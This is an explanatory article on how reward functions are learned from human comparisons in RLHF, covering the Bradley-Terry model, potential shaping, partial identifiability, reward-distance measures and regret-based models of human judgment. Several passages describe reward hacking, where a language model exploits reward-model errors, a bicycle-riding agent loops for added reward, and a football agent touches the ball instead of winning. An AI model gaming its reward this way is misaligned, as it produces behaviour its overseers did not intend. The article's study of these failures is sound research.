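# The shape of reward functions learned from human feedback

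## What a learned reward function is and what its shape means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains software toward goals that are hard to write down as a formula. People compare two samples of the software's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its scores then serve as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Early experiments used simulated robots and video games, but most people first encountered the method through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages in training a language model, alongside imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

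A reward for a checkable problem can be very simple, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward fitted to human choices need not be this simple. It may give a different number at every step, depend on dozens of features of what it scores, or give nearly all ordinary behaviour the same score. Experiments can partly answer how far the two kinds of reward differ. The comparison also raises the question of whether, in principle, a reward that helps a learner along can also be a simple and faithful statement of what people want.

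### States, actions, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that makes a series of decisions in some environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. In Lambert's example, the agent is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. It learns by adjusting its policy over many attempts to get more reward.

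The agent tries to maximize its return, the total reward over a whole attempt (an "episode"). Many set-ups discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Reward covers only a single step, so a step with a poor reward can still lead to a state of high value.

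### A corridor of five cells

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with the goal in cell 5. The agent moves one cell left or right at each step, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Every step earns a reward of -1, and the episode ends when the agent enters cell 5. This is the true reward, which defines the task and against which any learned reward for the corridor is judged.

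An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal takes four steps and gets a return of -4. An agent that turns back once on the way takes six steps and gets -6. The shortest route therefore has the largest return. Under the best policy, the values of cells 1 to 4 are -4, -3, -2 and -1. These values rise steadily toward the goal, but the reward is the same for every step, so the reward for a single step doesn't show which way to go.

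Giving a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise keeps the same goal but changes how speed affects the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) analyzes a nearly identical line of five states with this reward. Without discounting, every move has a value of 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually and taking longer doesn't reduce the return. Even a simple reward can therefore leave out something the designer cares about, such as speed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest path becomes the best one, and cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the corridor would have values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73.

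### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In the corridor the designer knows the true reward. For tasks where nobody does, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a procedure that much later work follows. The agent acts for a while under its current policy. The system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the recording and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model gives a number to each step, and the score R of a clip is the sum of those numbers. A formula then turns two clip scores into a prediction about the person:

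P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work in the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

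The model is trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If clip A scores 1 point higher than clip B, the loss is 0.31 when the person picked A and 1.31 when they picked B. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen clips and lowers those of rejected ones. This push weakens as the chosen clip's lead grows, from a strength of 0.27 at a lead of 1 point to below 0.01 at 5 points. When the person calls two clips equal, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, so training draws the scores together.

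People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted preference at or below 95% however large the gap in scores. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of test tasks with simulated judges, multiplies the scores by a "rationality constant". At zero the judge chooses at random, and as the constant grows the judge comes closer to always picking the clip with more true reward. With a constant of 3, scores of 2 and 1 would give a predicted preference of 95% instead of 73%. Some of the simulated judges also make the wrong choice one time in ten, and others give more weight to the end of a clip. The size of the gap between two learned scores therefore depends on both how much better one clip is and how consistently the judges said so.

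In the corridor, one clip might show the agent walking from cell 1 to cell 3, and another might show it walking back. Each clip lasts two steps and totals -2 under the true reward, so the formula predicts that preferences will split evenly between them. Christiano and colleagues found many such ties when a program, instead of a person, judged clips from video games that seldom give points. But a person may well prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal to the one in which it retreats. If people regularly do, the reward model can fit their choices only by giving the two clips different totals, and the reward it learns will no longer be -1 for every step.

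### One score for a whole answer

With language models, the same loss applies to answers instead of clips. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs a single number. The prompt is the state, and the entire answer is the action. In the standard set-up, the answer does not determine the next prompt, the episode ends after one step, and discounting has no role. A five-hundred-word answer gets one number, which does not show which sentences raised or lowered it.

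The learner does not maximise that number alone. It starts from a model that already writes well, and unlimited pursuit of the score would pull it away from there, toward answers that exploit errors in the reward model without being any good. This is reward hacking. The usual remedy, which according to Lambert most RLHF implementations still use in 2026, subtracts a penalty for drift:

average score - λ × KL(current model, starting model)

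KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's answers have moved from the starting model's. For each answer the current model writes, we divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm. KL is the average of the results. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3, so if λ is 0.05, the penalty for that answer is about 0.12 points of reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ. The penalty slows reward hacking but does not remove its cause, and Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem.

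### Three meanings of "shape"

Researchers use "the shape of a reward" in at least three senses, and a claim that is true for one may not be true for the others.

**Spread over steps.** A sparse reward is zero on almost every step, while a dense reward gives feedback on most steps. The corridor's reward of -1 per step is never zero, but Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, class this kind of reward as an extreme form of sparse reward. Its value never changes, so the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one only by the return. A dense reward for the same corridor might be 0 for a step to the right and -2 for a step to the left. The best policy is still to walk right, but the reward for a single step now distinguishes right from left.

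**Dependence on features.** Reward functions also differ in how much of the input the score depends on and how complicated the rule is. The dense corridor reward just described is simple because it depends only on direction. Jenner and Gleave (2022) make the same distinction in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, where they separate rewards with few non-zero outputs from rewards that rely on few features. They point out that a dense reward can still be easy to understand if, say, it takes only two values, depending on which region the agent is in. In language models, rewards are often sparse but complicated. A single score at the end of an essay is about as sparse as a reward can be, but the rule that produces it may depend on tone, length, accuracy, formatting and much else.

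**Distribution over outputs.** Suppose a language model writes many answers to one prompt and a reward model scores them all. The scores may lie close together (flat), have a long tail on one side (skewed), or stop rising once answers are fairly good (saturating). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures flatness by reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean score, taken over the answers that the current policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model scores four equally likely answers 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.47. Both rank the answers identically, so they get the same result on the usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. But the variance is about 0.07 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Rescaling the scores does not always fix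 this, because most of a reward model's range may cover gibberish that the policy never writes. Because the variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to write, the same reward model can be flat for one language model and well spread for another.

### Why the shape matters

The most familiar reason to care about a reward function's shape is that it affects how fast an agent learns. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, and it learned fastest with a dense reward that grew as the fingertip came closer. It learned more slowly and erratically with a reward of -1 per step. Christiano and colleagues had earlier suggested that human feedback might provide a "better-shaped reward" than the true one. For language models, Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance makes training slow even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

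A reward function's shape also affects how easily people can check it before using it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that training an agent and watching what it does is a poor test, because if the agent fails, the fault may lie with the reward or with the training. They recommend examining the reward itself, which they expect to be easier to understand than the policy. This is more true of some rewards than others. Jenner and Gleave drew a ten-by-ten grid in which one corner square gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, which makes the purpose plain. When they added terms for the distance to the goal, the best policy stayed the same but the picture became hard to read.

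The shape of a reward function also affects what the trained system ends up doing. In the experiments with the simulated arm, the dense reward led to faster learning but worse final performance. Arms trained on a reward of -1 per step reached the target two to three times sooner and stayed there longer, although this reward works well only where an untrained agent reaches the goal by chance often enough. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

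A small, unintended dependence on one feature can have visible effects too. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its chatbots' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not say whether the signal was based on human comparisons. It applied the reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but the other personalities also mentioned goblins.

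## Theory: what human comparisons leave undetermined

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still predict exactly the same human choices. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because both functions fit every new choice equally well, and a reward model may learn either one. This is called partial identifiability. Human choices determine only part of a learned reward's shape, and the rest depends on the network's starting weights and how it was trained.

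### Constants that cancel

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change its prediction. For example, adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the score of a k-step clip by kc. If both clips have k steps, the predicted choice stays the same.

In the five-cell corridor, adding 2 to every step turns the true reward of -1 into +1. Comparisons of two-step clips cannot distinguish these two rewards, which lead to opposite behaviour. At +1 per step, the four-step and six-step walks return 4 and 6 instead of -4 and -6, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish them. In a fix of this kind, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 artificially labelled pairs to each dataset to determine the constant, and the learned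 rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

The constant doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends and discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra point per step adds 1 / (1 - 0.9) = 10 points to every policy's return.

With language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, so adding any number to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predicted choices. Suppose the model scores two answers to an arithmetic question 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt 7 and 5. Subtracting 10 from both poems' scores would put them below the arithmetic answers without changing either prediction, so the original scores were no evidence that the poems were better. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that such a shift does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within each prompt.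 The share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts can therefore be anything from zero to nearly all of it. A model trained to reproduce ratings, such as marks out of ten, can shift its scores less freely, because its loss grows when its average score for a prompt moves away from the average rating.

These offsets don't affect which answer is best for a given prompt, and some training methods remove them. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each prompt and standardises their scores within the group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that this cancels any constant the scores share. The offsets become a problem when someone compares raw scores across prompts, say to keep only the answers above a cut-off.

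### Scale and the noise in people's choices

The size of a learned gap between two scores partly reflects how consistently people choose, which the rationality constant represents. Multiplying every score by 3 and dividing the rationality constant by 3 gives the same predictions, so comparisons determine only the product of the scores and the constant.

The scale of a reward model's scores does not affect which policy is best unless training includes a KL penalty, but differences in scale make score margins hard to compare across models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) therefore divides each model's margins by the standard deviation of its rewards.

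So far, one rationality constant has applied to every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines what happens when some differences are easier to notice than others. For example, answers A, B and C might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with B obviously better than C but A's merits taking effort to notice. People might then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet if people make all three comparisons equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%.

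More votes of the same kind would not correct the order. Xing proves that any reward can fit the same choice probabilities, given suitable assumptions about how much attention people paid to each pair and which answer they tend to pick by default. A near-even vote may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that people missed a large difference. The problem also appears in real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers. Xing found circular patterns in the strength of those preferences that are too large to be sampling noise and that no single set of scores can reproduce.

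### Potential shaping

Constants and scale are simple changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can also add a term that varies from step to step, and so makes the reward look completely different, without changing the best policy. The new reward is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Here s and s' are the states before and after the step, a is the action, and γ is the discount factor. The potential, Φ, assigns a number to each state. The designer may choose it freely, apart from conditions on how episodes end. The added term, γΦ(s') - Φ(s), is called potential shaping.

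The proof adds up the extra reward over an episode. The return multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, counting from zero, so over three steps the extra terms are

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) - Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀) because it does not choose where it starts. If the end term is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

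In an endless task, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the designer can subtract the last potential at the final step. The course notes *Reward Shaping* include this correction in their version of the theorem.

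Ignoring the condition on terminal states can reverse what the agent learns. In the corridor, with a reward of -1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, a four-step walk to the goal returns -3.44, a six-step walk -4.69, and never arriving -10. If the goal is given a potential of -11 instead of 0, these returns become -10.66, -10.53 and -10, leaving out the start term, which is the same for all routes. The agent should then stay away from the goal.

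In a correct example, the potential of each cell is minus its distance from the goal, so cells 1 to 5 have potentials of -4, -3, -2, -1 and 0. With no discounting, a step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns -1 + (-2) - (-3) = 0, and the step back earns -1 + (-3) - (-2) = -2. Every step to the right scores 0 and every step to the left scores -2, except that pushing against the wall in cell 1 scores -1, because the agent stays where it is. This is the dense corridor reward from the previous section, apart from the step into the wall. The direct walk from cell 1 now returns 0 instead of -4, and a walk with one step back returns -2 instead of -6. Both returns rise by 4, so the gap of 2 between them remains. Minus the distance is also the value of each cell under the best policy, so the shaped reward equals the advantage, which measures how much return a step gives up compared with the best available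 one.

Extra reward that does not come from a potential can lead an agent to repeat a loop instead of reaching its goal. If steps to the right earned a bonus of 3 and steps to the left had no matching deduction, moving back and forth between two cells would earn 3 - 2 = 1 point per round trip, indefinitely. Similarly, one program meant to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop to keep collecting an added reward. An undiscounted potential prevents this because its contributions sum to zero whenever the agent returns to the same state.

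Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, adding any term other than potential shaping to the reward may make a worse policy look best. Jenner and colleagues showed that this generally holds even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that the agent might be able to choose among the remaining moves.

Potential shaping can still speed up learning considerably. Wiewiora (2003) explains part of the effect in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. An agent that learns estimates of future return makes the same updates whether it receives the shaped reward or receives the original reward and starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess at the value of each state.

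### Clips and whole episodes

Whether human comparisons can detect potential shaping depends on what people compare. Suppose they compare complete walks from cell 1 to the goal. Shaping by distance adds 4 points to every walk, so the differences in reward between walks stay the same, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

Clips are different because they start and end in different places. Without discounting, shaping changes a clip's total by the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. The total for the clip from cell 1 to cell 3 rises from -2 to 0, and the total for the reverse clip falls from -2 to -4. The predicted probability that a person chooses the clip that approaches the goal therefore rises from 50% to 98%, so showing this one pair to enough people can distinguish the two rewards. Shaping changes the totals of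 two clips with the same first and last cells by the same amount, so comparing those clips can't distinguish the rewards.

If a reward model fitted to many varied clips contains a term that rises toward the goal, that term probably comes from people's choices. A term of the same form may mean nothing in a model fitted only to complete episodes from one starting state, because the model would fit the data equally well without it.

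Comparisons of language-model answers resemble comparisons of whole episodes, because people choose between complete answers to one prompt. A trainer could assign a potential to every unfinished answer and give reward word by word, and the reward would fit the comparisons just as well as long as finished answers had a potential of zero. When the whole answer counts as one step, the shaping term reduces to minus the potential of the prompt, which is again an offset for each prompt that comparisons cannot detect.

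### What each kind of comparison determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. In the table, "noisy" means that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a known rationality constant, and "noiseless" means that they always pick the option with the higher return. "Restricted shaping" means potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential.

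| What people compare | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, noisy | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole episodes, noisy | Restricted shaping; rewards for steps that no episode can reach |
| Clips of any length, noiseless | Scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |
| Whole episodes, noiseless | At least scale, restricted shaping and rewards for unreachable steps |
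| Gambles between whole episodes, noiseless | Exactly scale, restricted shaping and rewards for unreachable steps |

The restriction on starting states follows from the telescoping sum. Shaping by distance adds 4 points to an episode that starts in cell 1 but only 2 to one that starts in cell 3, and comparisons between two such episodes can reveal the difference.

Noisy choices determine more about a reward function than perfect ones. When a judge errs more often on close calls, the error rate shows how much better one clip is than another, while perfect choices show only which is better. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or an even chance of 3 or nothing. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.5 on average. If a learned reward puts the large prize at 1.5 instead of 3, the prizes are still in the correct order, but the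 agent values the gamble at only 0.75 and turns it down.

In ordinary practice, comparisons between clips determine less about the reward than the theorem implies. The theorem allows comparisons between clips of any length. Comparing a single step with an empty clip, for example, would fix the constant that equal-length clips leave undetermined. Skalse and colleagues left limits on clip length to future work. They also assume that people's errors follow the model exactly, and the differences in reward are only as reliable as that assumption. Xing's example with three answers shows that even the order can be wrong when the assumption fails.

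Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will act in the environment where people made the comparisons, since the rewards that fit usually share a best policy. In a new environment, it can cause problems. If someone adds a door from cell 2 of the corridor to cell 4, no earlier clip will have shown that step, and the learned reward for it could be anything. Ambiguity from potential shaping remains harmless, because shaping preserves the best policy however the environment moves the agent between states.

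Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, deal with the remaining ambiguity by choosing the policy, or other output, whose worst loss under any reward that fits the data is smallest. If that loss is too large, the data are not informative enough for the intended use. When the desired output is itself a reward, the one with the smallest worst loss may not fit the data, much as the centre of a ring does not lie on the ring.

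In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let judges say that two clips are incomparable, for instance because one shows faster driving and the other safer driving. The learner then fits a separate reward for each objective. With two objectives, ideal data under their model determine the rewards except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the data equally well. The data still determine the sum of the objectives and the best policy for that sum.

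### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Shaping and rescaling can alter every number in a reward function without affecting behaviour, so comparing two rewards number by number is misleading. The EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes shaping before it compares them. It first replaces each reward with

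C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') - M(s) - γm

M(s) is the average reward for a random action that takes the agent from s to a random state, and m is the average of M over all states. If shaping lowers the reward for every step out of a state, it also lowers that state's M, and the two changes cancel.

The corridor shows this in numbers. Take γ = 1, treat the goal as a cell where the agent stays and earns 0, and average over all five cells. Under the true reward, M is -1 for cells 1 to 4 and 0 for the goal. Under the reward shaped by distance, M is 1, 0, -1, -2 and -2 for cells 1 to 5. In both cases m is -0.8, and the corrected rewards agree:

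| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Both after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | -1 | 0 | -0.2 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | -1 | -2 | -0.2 |
| Cell 4 to the goal | -1 | 0 | 0.8 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps and defines the distance as √((1 - ρ) / 2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. Gleave and colleagues proved that if the sample covers the relevant steps, a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the best policy for one reward when the other is correct.

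They tested this in a simulated maze, using comparisons generated from the true reward. A reward learned from these comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true one, depending on the sample of steps. A policy trained on it had a true return of -5.57, compared with -5.19 for a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.40 to 0.93, and policies trained on them had true returns of about -27 and -31.

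They also built a reward to defeat the test. It matched the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, which gave more reward than the real one. The distance between the two rewards was 0.02 on steps from random movement, because the agent seldom came near the false goal, and almost zero on an expert's steps. On a mixture of the two, it was 0.40. A policy trained on this reward scored -30.4, so a low distance shows only that the rewards are similar on the kinds of steps sampled.

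EPIC's averages have a related weakness, which is that they include impossible steps, such as a jump in the corridor from cell 1 straight to the goal. A neural network may not give a sensible number for a jump like this if it was never trained on one, although a formula would. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues raised this objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) and proposed DARD, a distance that uses steps closer to those the environment allows.

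*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. One version cancels shaping by using each reward's own values under a fixed policy, such as random movement. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large one guarantees that some change of policy would lose a lot of return. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance correlated at 0.856 with the return actually lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

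STARC is harder to use in large environments, where its values have to be estimated. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) avoids values and adapts EPIC's averages to small samples. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps if the agent can jump anywhere, but fewer than 400 if it moves one square at a time. In the paper's experiments, the new distance was better than the earlier ones for identifying when two rewards came from the same agent.

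## Models of human judgment: what is learned when people reward progress

A reward model fitted to varied clips can learn a term that rises as the agent nears the goal, but only if people's choices favour progress. This depends on what people consider when they compare clips. The fitting procedure of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people consider only the total reward within each clip, not where the agent ends up. Their human raters seem to have broken this assumption by rewarding progress in Atari games.

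### Partial return and regret

The total reward within a clip is its partial return. If people judge by partial return,

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(partial return of A - partial return of B)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula from before, written in terms of the difference between the scores.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes, the formulas are

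regret = V*(first state) - [partial return + V*(last state)]

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B - regret of A)

V* is the value of a state under the best policy, so V*(first state) is the most reward the agent could have earned from where the clip began. The bracketed term is the reward the agent earned during the clip plus the most it can still earn afterward.

In the corridor, both two-step clips have the same partial return but very different regret:

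| Clip | Partial return | V* of first cell | V* of last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 3 | -2 | -4 | -2 | 0 |
| Cell 3 to cell 1 | -2 | -2 | -4 | 4 |

The partial return model predicts that preferences will split 50-50, while the regret model predicts that people will choose the clip moving right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-4)), or about 98%.

Partial return and regret can also favour opposite clips. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because the car has not yet lost any reward, while regret favours the second because the car did as well as it could from a bad position.

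When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of a step is V*(s) - Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. This is the negative of the advantage. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it still has positive regret because tickets lose money on average. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either partial return or regret, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

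If each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the accounts make the same predictions about two clips that start from the same state and run to the end of the task. Comparing such clips therefore cannot show which account is right.

### Which account fits people better

To test the accounts, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each step costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers removed 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and 35 more who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, leaving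 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

Because the true reward was known, the researchers could calculate both statistics for every clip and see which predicted the choices better. They also fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons, with the fitted weights rescaled so the largest is 1.

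| Account | Weight on V* of first state | Weight on partial return | Weight on V* of last state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | -1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Weights fitted to the choices | -0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

Regret fits better than partial return, achieving about five sixths of the flexible account's improvement over guessing, compared with half for partial return. The fitted weights show that people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it collected on the way. They adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

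None of the accounts predicts individual choices well. A loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 56%. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the accounts make different predictions, so the gap might be smaller for clips drawn at random. The participants also knew the true reward, unlike raters in ordinary RLHF.

A better account of people's choices should also produce better rewards. Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to the human comparisons under each account and computed the best policy for each reward. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, the regret policy scored 0.999 and the partial return policy scored -12.7 when the data contained no clips that ended early. Most of this gap comes from the constant that equal-length clips leave undetermined. With early-ending clips included,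 both accounts gave near-optimal policies with enough data, but regret did so more often with small sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons. Knox and colleagues found no significant difference between the accounts when they tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same rules.

In other tests, a program made the choices by following either the regret or the partial return account exactly, and the learner assumed the same account. With 30 comparisons, the learner reached near-optimal behaviour in 83 of 100 random grids under regret and 73 under partial return. With 3,000 comparisons, it did so in 96 and 91.

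Regret's advantage has a theoretical explanation. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action. Knox and colleagues used this to prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons always determine the set of best policies, even if people never make mistakes and all clips have the same length. A constant that changes which actions are best, like the extra 2 points per step in the corridor, also changes the regret of clips, so comparisons can detect it.

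Fitting a reward under the regret account is harder, however, because the learner needs V* for each candidate reward, and the candidate changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues approximated V* using a set of policies prepared in advance (70 for the delivery game), and they expect such a set to be difficult to prepare for complex tasks. Fitting a reward under partial return does not require V* and remains the usual choice.

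### Fitting partial return to people who judge by regret

If people judge by regret but the software assumes partial return, what does it learn? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, answer this by writing both accounts in the same form:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of g over A - sum of g over B)

In the partial return model, g is the reward for a step, while in the regret model it is the advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) - V*(s). The software fits g to the choices and labels the result "reward" in either case. If the choices are based on regret, this "reward" is actually an approximation of the advantage.

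In the corridor, the learned function would match the reward shaped by distance, with 0 for a step to the right and -2 for a step to the left. The match is not specific to the corridor. With V* as the potential, the shaped reward is

R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') - V*(s)

The first two terms average to Q*(s, a) over the possible next states, by the definition of Q*, so the whole expression averages to the advantage, Q*(s, a) - V*(s). Terminal states have a V* of zero, as the shaping theorem requires, so the best policy stays the same.

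The result can also be proved directly, without the theorem. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative one. If an agent's reward is the advantage, its total reward can't exceed 0, and is 0 only if the agent always takes a best action. Every state then has a value of 0 under the best policy, so the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards alone. For the same reason, the discount factor used in training doesn't affect which policy is best, although with an ordinary reward it often does.

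A reward function learned using the wrong model of human judgment can still lead to the right behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why the partial-return assumption has worked so well in practice, even though it describes human judgment poorly.

Learning an advantage function also makes reinforcement learning redundant in principle. An agent normally needs it because the reward for one step doesn't show the step's long-term effects. The advantage includes those effects, so the agent can take the action with the highest score in each state. A search or training procedure may still be useful when there are too many actions to score one by one, as with all possible answers to a prompt.

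If a developer trains a policy on the scores anyway, learning should be fast. Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. In 100 random grids, they learned an approximate advantage function from 100,000 error-free comparisons based on regret. Q-learning improved faster when trained on this function than on the true reward, and fastest on the exact advantage.

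The set-up favoured the learned function in some ways. It used more than 50 times as many comparisons as the human study, and the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on learned functions of this kind. The estimates also started at zero, which is already the correct value for every best action when the reward is the exact advantage.

### How a small constant can trap the agent

A learned advantage function is only approximate, and its scores can all be off by the same constant. This error can ruin the result, but it does not show up in comparisons between equal-length clips. Suppose the fit adds 1.1 to every step in the corridor. A step to the right then scores 1.1 instead of 0, and a step to the left scores -0.9 instead of -2.

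An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each cell still walks straight to the goal, but one trained to maximize total score does not. Walking directly from cell 1 earns 4.4 points and ends the episode. Stepping right and then left earns 1.1 - 0.9 = 0.2 points and returns the agent to the same cell, so without discounting it can earn more by repeating this loop indefinitely than by finishing. The constant has effectively turned the true reward of -1 per step into +0.1, and potential shaping cannot undo that. With a constant below 1, every loop would have lost points.

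The opposite error is also possible. In a task that the agent should continue forever, a learned reward function that gives every loop a negative total reward will push the agent to end the episode.

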